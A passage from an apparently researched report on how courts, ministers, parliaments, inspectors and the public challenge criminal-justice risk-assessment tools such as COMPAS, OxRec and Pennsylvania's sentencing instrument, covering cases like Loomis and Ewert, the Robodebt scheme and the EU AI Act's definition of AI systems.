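By 2016 Wisconsin had used COMPAS statewide for several years without completing a study of how accurately it predicted reoffending there. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin found the research from elsewhere mixed. A New York study reported satisfactory accuracy. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners. A later Californian study found that the general scale met the usual standard but the violence scale did not. The justices said they were in no position to assess the science.

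The court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department explained that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. The department expected staff to disagree with the score in about 10 percent of cases. The court expected judges to use similar discretion, and thought a score could contribute to an individual sentence as long as it did not determine that sentence.

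The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed it treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that the questions were the same for men and women, and that COMPAS then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court did not know which description was correct, but it held that using sex made the predictions more accurate.

Loomis also made this argument harder to win by not claiming a violation of equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified unequal treatment by the state. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court used that rule to strike down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had statistics about young men's drinking, but the court found them too loose a basis for treating the sexes differently. A defendant who raises equal protection from the start can at least argue that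 accuracy alone does not justify counting sex as a factor.

#### The required warnings

The Wisconsin court allowed judges to consider COMPAS but barred them from using it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also said that the score must not be decisive in judging whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS assessment must state these limits and give five warnings:

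- The owner has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores use group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not particular individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, no one has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
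- The developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply together. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone, but may consider it when deciding whether that person can be safely supervised in the community. When the choice is between probation and prison, a judge who finds supervision unsafe has largely decided on prison.

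The warnings give judges reasons to doubt a score but no guidance on how to act on that doubt. A judge who learns that COMPAS may overstate the risk of minority defendants reoffending still does not know whether it has done so for the defendant in the case, or by how much. The judge could reasonably ignore the score, but the court did not require that.

Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to state on the record how relevant and reliable they found the tool. At the oral argument, the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Northpointe, which sells COMPAS, had offered to submit a brief, but the majority refused it without giving a reason. Abrahamson thought this was a mistake because "the court needed all the help it could get". The brief would have been biased, but the justices could have allowed for that, and they cited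 the company's guide anyway.

### The defence that the score was only one factor

In both states, the appeal failed largely because the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. Malenchik had been on probation when he committed the offence, prosecutors had twice sought to revoke his probation in an earlier case, and the judge thought him dishonest. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. Plausibly, then, neither man would have received a lighter sentence without the score.

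However, the defence is much weaker as a general answer to complaints about scores. A score can be one of ten factors and still decide a case when the other nine are evenly balanced. The number of factors is therefore a poor measure of how much any one of them mattered.

The other factors may also overlap with the score. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, and the judge in *Loomis* cited criminal history separately before saying that the high scores reinforced his assessment. Suppose a judge initially puts a defendant's chance of reoffending at 50 percent, and a record like the defendant's is three times as common among people who reoffend as among those who do not. The record should raise the judge's estimate to 75 percent. If a high score merely reflects that record, the estimate should stay at 75 percent. A judge who treats the score as separate evidence of equal strength will raise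 the estimate to 90 percent.

COMPAS uses some other information, so a score may add to what the judge already knows. Without the weights, however, the judge cannot tell how much of the score reflects new information. The Indiana Supreme Court saw no problem with such overlap, because pre-sentence reports often repeat information. But a risk score does not show which facts it repeats, whereas a reader can recognise a conviction that a report mentions twice.

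#### Why influence is hard to prove

In Wisconsin, a defendant who says that a judge relied on an improper factor has to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The main evidence is what the judge said in court, and that can be ambiguous. In Malenchik's case, the transcript had so little punctuation that the appeal justices could not tell whether the judge had said that the questionnaires showed a high risk of reoffending or that they showed what treatment Malenchik needed.

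Judges may also explain the same decision differently later. At sentencing, Loomis's judge listed the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. At the hearing on Loomis's request for a new sentence, he said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without them. He may have been sincere, but people do not always know what influenced them, and a judge defending an earlier decision has a reason to think it was sound. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted his statement and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight.

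Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result and wrote separately to say that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. She took "rely" to mean depend on the score, and "consider" to mean weigh it with other facts. The distinction makes sense as advice to a careful judge, but an appeal court would struggle to enforce it, because a judge who depended on the score could give the same reasons as one who only weighed it.

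With enough cases, researchers can measure how often a high rating affects sentences, for example by comparing defendants just above the cut-off for that rating with those just below it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, but 60 percent of those above the cut-off go to prison compared with 50 percent of those below, the rating probably explains the difference. In that case, about 10 in every 100 defendants just above the cut-off went to prison because of the rating, assuming that it never made a judge more lenient. No individual defendant could use this result alone to prove that the rating changed his sentence, because nobody could tell which 10 were affected.

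Such a study also needs records linking scores to sentences, which outside researchers in England and Wales lacked for OASys. A score's influence is easier to prove when a rule fixes its effect, as in Louisiana, where a moderate rating is enough to prevent a parole hearing.

The same difficulty can defeat a claim by a victim's family. Brenner and colleagues describe a New Jersey case in which a court released a defendant after a PSA assessment, and the defendant then killed a man. The man's family sued the foundation behind the tool under product liability law. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2019 because the PSA was not a "product", and added that the family's failure to show that the PSA had caused the death might be another reason to dismiss it.

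### *Ewert* and the duty to have evidence

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner in Canada, was convicted in 1984 of murder and attempted murder. The federal prison service assessed him with five tools that estimate things such as the risk of violence. According to the summary in Law Times, *Supreme court*, he argued that researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that no research confirmed that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners.

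The risk scores could affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearing and eligibility for escorted absences, as Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success in the SCC's*. They also stayed with prisoners for a long time. A later judgment listed in vLex's *Ewert v. Canada (Attorney General) et al* (2015) cites the trial judge's remark that a score sticks to an offender "like a branding".

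Ewert first complained within the prison system. The Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v Canada* reports that officials admitted concerns about using the tools on Indigenous prisoners and promised to seek an independent opinion, but never obtained one. They closed the complaint in 2005 and told him they would review their assessment tools. In 2007 a judge and an appeal court relied on that promised review when they dismissed his case. He sued again, and it emerged that the prison service had never completed the research.

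This time the trial judge found that the prison service had broken its duty under the Corrections and Conditional Release Act and violated Ewert's rights under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Federal Court of Appeal set that decision aside, as Law360 Canada's *CONSTITUTIONAL ISSUES* (2018) recounts. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled seven to two for Ewert on the statute. The Act required the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate, and the court treated the tools' results as such information.

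In Ewert's case, it was enough that the prison service had known about the concerns for years, had kept using the tools and had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners. He did not have to prove that the tools overestimated his risk or that of Indigenous prisoners in general. The Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, *Case in Brief* (2018), says the burden is on prison authorities to show that such tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners.

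Wisconsin had a similar gap in its evidence, because nobody had completed a COMPAS validation study there. Loomis had to show that the missing study made his sentence unfair, so he could get only a warning about it. Ewert, however, could point to a statute that made the agency responsible for accuracy. The statute also made the judges' task easier, because they could ask whether the prison service had done its checks without settling a scientific dispute about the tools.

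The remedy was modest after such a long fight. The court declared that the prison service was breaching its duty, according to Schmitz (2018), in *SCC rules prison service must take all reasonable steps to ensure parole*. A declaration states the law but does not itself rescore a prisoner or give him a new parole hearing. meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018) said that, in practice, the prison service had to review the tools for cultural bias or stop using them. It could therefore keep any tool that passed a proper test.

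Pi and colleagues advise people who contest AI systems to base their case on procedural rights, not only on technical objections, and to keep up the pressure after an initial success. Ewert's case supports both recommendations. He won by arguing that the agency had neglected a duty. Proving that the tools were inaccurate would have required research that did not exist. The abandoned review shows why someone needs to check whether the agency keeps its promises.

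### Other legal routes after *Loomis*

In *People v. Younglove* (2019), a Michigan appeal court rejected a due process challenge to COMPAS for much the same reason as the Wisconsin court. The Michigan court said that the assessment was only a recommendation and that the sentencing judge could decide how much weight to give it. Defendants who make the same argument elsewhere will probably lose too, unless they can show that the score determined the sentence.

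A Wisconsin prisoner named Henderson brought an equal protection claim instead. According to Brenner and colleagues, he alleged that officials supported using COMPAS for parole decisions although they knew it was biased against African Americans, and that they would not pay Northpointe for an upgrade to correct the bias. In March 2020 a federal judge refused Northpointe's request to dismiss the claim at that stage, holding that *Loomis* did not settle it because Loomis had argued only due process. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

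Henderson's claim about the upgrade matters because American courts generally require proof of intentional discrimination to find an equal protection violation. Unequal error rates alone, such as those ProPublica calculated for COMPAS, are not enough. If officials knew of a bias and declined an available correction, a court might infer intent from their decision to keep using the score. The officials could reply that they doubted that the bias existed or that the correction would work, so the prisoner would need their correspondence as well as statistics.

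Defendants in Iowa argued that no law allowed judges to use risk tools at sentencing. An appeal court agreed in two cases, but the Iowa Supreme Court overturned both decisions in 2018. This kind of argument is easy to make, because a lawyer can read the statute without seeing the formula. A win may not last, though, since the legislature can pass a law that permits the tool.

### How far openness explains who wins

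Rost argues that ordering companies to disclose their formulas would solve most of the problem of justifying sentencing scores to the people they affect. Disclosure would have met Loomis's complaint that he could not see how COMPAS produced his result, but it probably would not have changed his sentence. Loomis had not identified a false answer whose effect he needed to calculate, nobody could have told from the weights alone whether COMPAS predicted well in Wisconsin, and the judge would still have said that he had enough other reasons for the sentence.

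In *Malenchik*, the court quoted warnings from the questionnaire's manual. The manual helped persuade the justices to limit the use of scores, but it did not help Malenchik himself. In *Ewert*, the main obstacle was missing research, which the prison service had never done and so could not have disclosed. Openness would have made these cases easier to argue, but the outcomes depended more on who had to prove what.

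A challenger can sometimes expose a bad formula from its results alone. Stewart describes an American case against iTutorGroup, a company whose hiring software filtered out applicants over 55. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, was able to show the pattern by comparing many applicants' results. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. A strict age limit is easy to find this way because it affects everyone above it. A small error in one weight of a risk score is much harder to find, and a single defendant does not have thousands of other people's results to compare.

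The challengers in *Flores* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* won on procedure. The courts gave them wider access to information about the scores but did not decide whether the scores were right. Such a ruling helps most when the challenger already suspects a specific fault.

Access to an algorithm does not help a challenger who has no legal claim. In six cases in Stewart's collection, people who sued online platforms got full access to the algorithms but lost because a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability. Sentences can be appealed, but a defendant who proves that the score was wrong can still lose if the court follows a rule that upholds any sentence with enough other support.

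An open formula, such as OxRec's, is no use to a litigant either unless someone does the calculation and brings the result to court.

Secrecy may also delay a decision. Of the 28 cases in which Stewart found that the challengers had no access to evidence, 17 were unresolved, compared with 31 of the 140 in which they had some. Disputes over access can take years, as they did in *Flores*, although some cases may be unresolved only because they are newer. A prisoner may finish his sentence before a court decides whether the score that lengthened it was lawful.

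## What ministers, parliaments and inspectorates can do

A court decides a case after someone sues, but a minister in charge of prisons or probation can reject a tool before staff score anyone with it, or press for staff everywhere to stop using it on the same day. Members of parliament can question the minister and change the law, and inspectors can read code that defendants don't see. All of them depend on advice from people who understand the formula, and those people often work for the organisation that uses it.

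| Power | What the minister needs to understand | Who can advise |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a tool | How the answers produce the category, and which law allows its use | Civil servants, government lawyers, the developers |
| Demanding validation | What researchers tested, on whom and when | Statisticians with no stake in the tool |
| Answering parliament | Whether anyone has checked the claim in the draft answer | Civil servants, who often have to ask the agency |
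| Inspection or audit | Which questions the inspectors examined and which they left out | The inspectorate or audit office |
| Pausing use | What staff will do instead | The agency, prosecutors and courts |
| Changing the law | Which tools the wording covers | Drafters, regulators, academics |

### Approving a tool

Before approving a score, a minister should be able to trace one example from a person's answers through to the risk category, and should know which law lets officials act on the result. A short formula is easier to trace, but the minister still needs to check the legal basis. Australian ministers let an unlawful formula run for years even though its arithmetic was simple enough for anyone to do.

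The formula belonged to a scheme called Robodebt, which calculated debts rather than risks. From 2015, Australian officials took benefit claimants' annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the average with the earnings people had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half and correctly reported no income. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight she claimed. But the law tied benefits to what people earned in each fortnight, which an annual average cannot show.

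In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the plan did not fit the existing law. In early 2015 civil servants told the social services minister that it would need new legislation. A few weeks later the cabinet papers stated that it needed none, and the commission found that the minister had taken the plan forward without asking why the advice had changed. He rejected the finding. The government stopped relying on income averages alone in November 2019, when it also conceded a test case in court. By then officials had claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of people. A minister who hears contradictory legal advice can ask to see both versions in writing, and that would probably have exposed the problem before the scheme began.

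Dutch ministers were less directly involved in decisions about OxRec. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the directors of the three probation organisations decide how to use and maintain the algorithms, with staff advising them as questions arise. The Inspectorate of Justice and Security held the organisations to the GDPR, not to the separate criminal justice directive. The GDPR required them to write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the privacy risks of using people's data and the measures to reduce them. They had written one for their advice work as a whole but left out the algorithms, missing a chance to alert someone to the risks.

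### Demanding validation

A minister who hears that researchers have validated a tool should ask what they tested. The Dutch probation organisations commissioned a validation study from OxRec's developers, but it tested the published equations, so it could not reveal the errors in the installed software. The organisations had no plans to repeat the study, and they had never commissioned one for their three points cards for sexual offences.

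An order to validate a tool should therefore require two checks. Statisticians should compare its predictions with what recent probation clients went on to do, and programmers should compare the software's results with examples worked out by hand. The Inspectorate recommended both, along with periodic retraining, which means re-estimating the weights from newer data. The ministry can pay for this work, and the probation organisations have asked it for money to improve how they manage algorithms.

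### The neighbourhood score and the minister's answer

OxRec uses a score for the neighbourhood where a person lives. Gijs van Dijck pointed out in 2020 that some Dutch neighbourhoods have relatively many residents with a migration background. The score could therefore act as a proxy variable, standing in for ethnicity, which OxRec does not record.

Van Nispen, a member of parliament, asked the government about this. The minister for legal protection replied on 18 August 2020 that including the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status, not by race, ethnicity, religion or origin. The probation organisations replied to Van Dijck that none of the questions concerned ethnicity.

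Both replies describe what the input measures, but Van Dijck had asked whom it affects. Suppose that living in a poor neighbourhood adds 2 percentage points to a person's risk score, and that 60 percent of suspects with a migration background live in such neighbourhoods, compared with 20 percent of other suspects. The input would then add an average of 1.2 points for suspects with a migration background and 0.4 for the others. The minister and Van Dijck would both be right, because the input would measure socio-economic status and also raise scores more for suspects with a migration background.

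The probation organisations could have looked for this effect by comparing the neighbourhood scores of people with and without a migration background. They could also have run OxRec with and without the neighbourhood score to see how much accuracy it added. The Inspectorate found that they had done no such research in the five years after Van Dijck's article. They had not carried out a human rights assessment either.

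The Inspectorate applied standards from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body. The Institute classes neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An organisation may use them only if it shows that they substantially improve the predictions, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm. It must also keep monitoring the tool's quality.

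The organisations defended the neighbourhood score by arguing that it barely changes the result. That suggests any unfair effect on one person is usually small, but it also means the score probably doesn't improve the predictions much. Nobody has measured the effect of removing income as a factor.

The Inspectorate concluded that the law prohibits OxRec in its present form because of these two inputs. It did not measure whether they had led to higher scores for people with a migration background. Under the institute's standards it did not have to, because an organisation that uses likely proxies must justify them. The reply contained no evidence that the neighbourhood score was not a proxy, and in 2020 the minister could have asked the civil servants who drafted it what evidence they had.

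### The answers of 4 March 2026

The Inspectorate's report led to two sets of parliamentary questions in February 2026. Struijs, of the party 50PLUS, asked how many serious violent offenders had been released early because of the errors. Coenradie, of JA21, asked whether it was responsible to drop proven risk factors for fear of "supposed discrimination". Claudia van Bruggen, who had just become state secretary for justice, answered both on 4 March.

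In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, Van Bruggen (2026) gave a single reply to five of Struijs's questions, including whether she would investigate the consequences of the errors. She regretted them but repeated her predecessor's argument that nobody can reconstruct officers' judgements, and she did not offer to have the stored scores recalculated.

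In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), Coenradie asked whether the government knew of anyone who had demonstrably been punished too heavily because of an algorithm. Van Bruggen answered "no" and referred to her predecessor's February letter. This answer means that the government has not identified such a case, and it is very weak evidence that none exists.

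Van Bruggen agreed with Coenradie that ignoring proxies such as neighbourhood, income and education could make predictions less realistic. The probation organisations would remove an input only if it led to an unjustified distinction between groups. This is consistent with the law, since an input that affects one group more can still be lawful. But the organisations had used both inputs since 2018 without producing the justification the institute's standards require.

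Coenradie also asked whether the algorithms only support officers' judgement, and how the process works. Van Bruggen answered that, according to the probation organisations, the tools serve as a "mirror" for the officer's own judgement and do not decide the matter. But the five officers whom the Inspectorate interviewed said that OxRec counted as much as their own estimate and sometimes settled the matter when they were in doubt, though some stressed that they could depart from it. The software asks for the officer's final judgement immediately after showing the score. Researchers at VU Amsterdam found that the score and the person's criminal record influenced officers' judgements of general risk the most. For violence, the score was the most important factor, although the researchers did not consider OxRec decisive for the final judgement.

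Van Bruggen had described the organisations' policy, but Coenradie wanted to know about their practice. Narrower questions are harder to answer with a description of policy. For example, a member of parliament could ask how many of the stored assessments get a different category under the corrected formula, and the organisations could count them.

### Inspectors and auditors

Inspectors can examine the records themselves, so they depend less on an agency's account. The Inspectorate began supervising algorithms in 2025 and chose the probation organisations for its first investigation, partly because of the earlier concern about discriminatory inputs. It cited Van Dijck's article on that concern and interviewed him. His warning so helped bring about an investigation five years later, and the inspectors also found the software errors.

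A minister quoting the investigation should know that the inspectors did not examine how the scores had affected officers' advice or how courts had used that advice. The inspectors wrote that it would be logical for the organisations to stop using OxRec temporarily if they could not repair the software quickly, but left the decision to the boards.

An audit office can do similar work. The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch Court of Audit, examines each ministry's spending and management every year. Its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026) includes a review of iTrechter, a police tool. iTrechter searches data from sensors, such as cameras that read number plates, for patterns that the police associate with particular crimes, but it does not give people a risk score. The police call each pattern a profile and each match a hit. The auditors looked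 at a team that uses hits to decide which cars to check on motorways. A single hit is not enough for officers to use their police powers.

The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile before the police use it, and no profile may run for more than a year. The motorway team often discusses its profiles with the people who build them, so corrections happen quickly. Dutch probation staff used OxRec for more than seven years with no similar deadline by which someone had to justify it again.

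However, the police had not carried out the legally required data protection impact assessment for iTrechter. Their approval form does not ask about indirect discrimination, and for some profiles they had not properly explained why they needed the data. They also do not generally record what hits lead to, so nobody can calculate how many of the hits officers follow up are correct. The motorway team adjusts its profiles based on experience, but if it checks only the cars iTrechter picks out, it learns little about the ones the software misses. The software is also so old that it could fail beyond repair, and the police have been trying to replace it for five years.

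Members of parliament can press a minister to act on such findings when they approve the ministry's annual accounts. When the Dutch lower house approved the justice ministry's accounts for 2024, it set conditions, including one about delays in criminal cases. The auditors found that the minister had not met some of them. If members set a condition about an algorithm, they would have to check a year later whether the minister had met it.

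### Pausing OxRec

In July 2025, the Inspectorate told the boards of the probation organisations about its first findings and warned them about the risks of using OxRec. Van Bruggen confirmed that the ministry had also heard about the findings in mid-2025. The organisations fixed one of the software errors in the autumn, and the Inspectorate delivered its final report in December. The organisations paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out.

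At the rate of the previous two years, probation staff would have completed about 25,000 OxRec assessments in those seven months. When asked why nobody had stopped the tool sooner, Van Bruggen said that a pause affected the daily work of many staff, who first needed new working arrangements. The organisations had told the Inspectorate that a pause would seriously harm their work, but the Inspectorate had not investigated whether this was true.

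The replacement was fairly simple. For example, officers still assess each person in the same structured way and a colleague then checks the result, according to the letter to parliament from the Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen, the ministry's directorate for sanctions. Preparing this must have taken some time, but that is a weak explanation for seven months. The organisations could also have warned prosecutors and judges much earlier that the percentages in their files were unreliable. The state secretary told parliament that the organisations had coordinated the pause with the prosecution service, the courts and the prison service, but did not say when.

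In an internal memo of 5 February, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), civil servants asked the state secretary of the time to agree to send the report and a covering letter to parliament. They wrote in the two-page memo that the organisations had decided to pause OxRec, and they predicted political attention, possibly including attention to neighbourhood and income. The memo did not describe the software errors or their estimated effect on the risk categories, which were covered in the letter. A state secretary who read only the memo would have known that OxRec was likely to attract criticism, but not what was wrong with the calculation.

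Pausing a tool also has drawbacks. The probation organisations had introduced OxRec partly to stop officers from relying on gut feeling, and nobody has published a test of whether staff predict better without it. The ministry wants them to resume using OxRec once they have made all the improvements. It saw no need to pause the three points cards for sexual offences, in which the Inspectorate had found no calculation errors. But nobody knows whether two of them predict well in the Netherlands.

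The Inspectorate asked for a progress report every six months, so the first would have been due in August 2026. Van Bruggen promised parliament a letter in the autumn that would also cover how any changes to the algorithms affect public safety. Members can judge that letter by whether it shows that the organisations have checked the whole installation, tested OxRec without the two likely proxies and recalculated the old scores.

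### Changing the law: the dispute over the EU AI Act

Parliaments can write duties such as testing and documentation into law, but they have to define which tools the law covers. The EU's AI Act classes systems that help law enforcement predict reoffending as high-risk. Organisations responsible for such a system have to manage its risks, keep technical records, ensure human oversight and meet standards of accuracy. These duties apply only to tools that count as AI systems.

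The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. The Inspectorate argued that OxRec meets this definition because a computer learned its weights from the records of Swedish prisoners whose later offending was known. It said that Static-99R and the other two points cards do not, because people devised their rules. On this view, OxRec is a high-risk AI system, but the Act does not cover a points card that predicts sexual reoffending.

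The probation organisations replied that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning while staff use it. That argument is weak because, under the Act's definition, a system "may" adapt after people start using it, so adaptation is optional. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, an article in the Dutch law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) agree with the Inspectorate on this point and add that most machine-learning systems in use today do not keep learning either.

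A better argument against calling OxRec AI is that its developers decided in advance which characteristics to include and how to combine them, and the computer only estimated the weights. A neural network might identify young suspects with many convictions as a separate group without anyone specifying that group. If the Act requires that kind of discovery, OxRec falls outside it. However, computer scientists also use the term "machine learning" for some methods that only estimate weights within a fixed structure, including one common in spam filters. The label depends partly on who uses the method and why. OxRec's purpose is to predict what individuals will do, and predictions are among the outputs the Act names.

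Bijlsma and colleagues doubt the distinction between OxRec and Static-99R. They think the Act's exception for systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons" is meant for simple tasks such as filtering a customer database. People wrote the rules for Static-99R, but they based them on data, choosing the items most closely associated with sexual reoffending and giving each a fixed number of points. However, a card that an officer fills in on paper is not machine-based and so cannot be an AI system.

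Both readings of the Act have awkward results. A broad reading could cover ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals. A narrow one would exclude scores that can affect a person's liberty, even though the Act classes that use as high-risk. The European Commission's guidelines are closer to the broad reading, but they are not binding, and the EU Court of Justice will make the final decision. A Dutch bill would make the national data protection authority the supervisor for high-risk systems. The authority's chair has already cited OxRec as an example of AI, so the probation organisations would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading.

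If OxRec is an AI system, its legality depends partly on how probation officers use it. The Act bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling the person. The Inspectorate considered that OxRec falls outside the ban because an officer makes the final assessment using other information too. Evidence that officers simply adopt the score would weaken that argument.

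The timetable has also changed. In January 2026 the Inspectorate wrote that most of the high-risk duties would apply to OxRec from 2 August 2030, because the organisations were already using it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as predicting reoffending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The 2030 date comes from a separate rule for older systems in public bodies, and the organisations should confirm that it still holds after the amendments. A system loses this later date if its design changes significantly after the high-risk duties begin. If the organisations retrain OxRec, as the Inspectorate recommends, and start using the new version after December 2027, they may have to comply at once.

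A legislature can avoid much of this argument by regulating the use of a score instead of the method behind it. Idaho's law on pretrial tools, for example, applies whether a tool's makers learned its weights from data or chose them by hand.

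## How the public examines and changes tools

Members of the public can try to change a risk tool before an agency adopts it or after staff start using it. Changes are easier before adoption because the agency has not yet trained staff or made decisions with the tool. After adoption, critics can point to real cases, but officials have past decisions to defend.

| What people can do | What they need | Main weakness |
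|---|---|---|
| Comment on a draft | The full draft, with its points and cut-offs | The body holding the hearing may have no power to drop the tool |
| Test the tool on released data | Scores or inputs, later outcomes for the same people, and a statistician | The agency usually decides what to release |
| Report individual cases | A person willing to speak, and their papers | The case may be unusual |
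| Bring a collective claim | A court or tribunal that can hear it, and evidence about the group | Harm to a group is hard to prove |
| Campaign or vote | Politicians or a ballot with power to end the tool's use | The result may not show what people objected to |

Testing a tool takes statistical training, as ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS did, but most people can judge its developers' choices once someone explains them. Developers decide which facts about a person to use, such as their job or schooling, and what counts as failure. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment* points out that pretrial tools often learn from records of missed court dates, although most people who miss court are not trying to avoid it. They may be homeless, lack childcare or have forgotten.

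Whoever sets the cut-off score also has to decide which mistake is worse. A judge may needlessly jail a defendant, who then loses his job while awaiting trial, or wrongly release one who then hurts someone. People who have been defendants or victims know things about the harm from each mistake that the data do not record.

### Pennsylvania's sentencing tool

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's Commission on Sentencing, which writes guidelines for judges, to adopt a risk tool for sentencing. The prison population had quadrupled, and lawmakers wanted judges to send low-risk people to alternatives to prison, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania’s proposed risk-assessment tool is racist, critics say* (2019). The commission published drafts in April 2015, April 2017, April and November 2018, and July 2019.

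The fifth draft, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019), gives people up to 18 points based on their age, sex, current offence, earlier convictions and any juvenile record. The developers used data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, and counted someone as reoffending if police arrested them in Pennsylvania within three years for any felony or misdemeanour and a conviction followed. Anyone could read this and ask, for example, why a minor misdemeanour should count the same as a robbery.

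#### What witnesses objected to

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing (2018) expected to adopt the third draft of its risk assessment tool on 14 June 2018, after three public hearings. At the Philadelphia hearing, Mark Houldin of the city's public defender office said the tool would "perpetuate incarceration", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported. Troy Wilson, a defence lawyer, said using it could amount to sentencing someone on chance. Jondhi Harrell, who founded a group for former prisoners, asked the commission not to reduce people to a number. On 13 June the commission postponed the vote to reassess the tool and hold more hearings, according to Senator Sharif Street, who opposed the draft.

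The Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission published a revised draft in November and held five more hearings in December. Witnesses objected to racial disparities, the tool's accuracy and the extra point it gave men, as WITF's *Algorithm to reform criminal sentencing in Pa. faces deluge of criticism* (2018) describes. Philadelphia's mayor feared the tool would put too many men and boys of colour in prison or under supervision, but he thought courts could use such tools fairly. He asked for oversight and proper evaluation, according to the City of Philadelphia's *Mayor Kenney submits testimony to the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission* (2018).

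#### An outside test and its reception

The commission then gave its data to a team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University and asked them to check the tool. Their results, which the commission printed with its fifth draft, come from these counts:

| | Did not reoffend | Reoffended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked low risk | 19,431 | 3,507 | 22,938 |
| Marked high risk | 10,967 | 11,947 | 22,914 |

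The students stressed that 48 percent of the people marked high risk did not reoffend, and they recommended using the tool only to identify low-risk people. The commission replied that the tool marked 77 percent of reoffenders as high risk and 64 percent of those who did not reoffend as low risk. It said these figures disproved the "myth" that the tool did no better than tossing a coin.

The commission was right that the tool beats chance. Of the people the tool marked high risk, 52 percent reoffended, compared with about 34 percent if it had marked half the sample at random. But a judge who assumed that everyone marked high risk would reoffend would be wrong about almost half of them. The tool also wrongly marked about three people high risk for every reoffender it marked low. A member of the public can reasonably accept that ratio if a high mark leads only to a further report, and reject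 it if the mark leads to a longer sentence.

The table counts half the sample as high risk, while the November draft's high category covered only about 16 percent of people. The 48 percent error rate therefore seems to come from a lower cut-off, and the rate for people in the draft's high category may have been different.

The commission accepted two of the students' four recommendations. It dropped a separate scale for crimes against a person because fewer than 5 percent of people committed such a crime and the scale produced too many false positives. The remaining tool predicts any new offence, although the legislature had asked for help in judging threats to public safety.

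The commission also raised the cut-off for high risk from 10 points to 12, which reduced the high-risk group from about 16 percent of people to under 5 percent. It had preferred to set cut-offs one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above and below the average score, arguing that this avoided a "political/unsystematic process" of weighing false positives against missed reoffenders. But that rule only determines roughly how many people get each label. Ignoring how many of those labels are wrong is also a value judgement, which the commission reversed when it moved the cut-off.

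It rejected the recommendation to stop counting sex. In its data, 35 percent of men and 26 percent of women reoffended. Removing the extra point given to men would have lowered every man's score by one. The cut-offs would also have fallen by one, because men made up 80 percent of the sample and largely determined the average, so every man would have stayed in the same category. Women's scores would not have changed, so with lower cut-offs the share of women rated high risk would have risen from 7.9 to 14 percent. The change would have harmed women without helping men, though people can still object in principle to counting sex.

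#### Hiding the score from the judge

The Pennsylvania Bar Association's governing body voted unanimously to recommend rejecting the tool. It added that judges did not need to see the score if the purpose was to get them more information. The commission adopted this idea. Earlier drafts would have given the judge a summary listing each factor, its points, the risk category and how accurate the tool was. In the fifth draft, the judge's form would show only "RNR Report Recommended" if a person scored low or high. An RNR report is a longer assessment of a person's risk, needs and likely response to treatment.

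A judge who sees no label cannot give it too much weight, but the defendant loses the summary that would have made an error easy to spot. A lawyer who suspected that the note on the form came from a mistake could still calculate the score from the published points.

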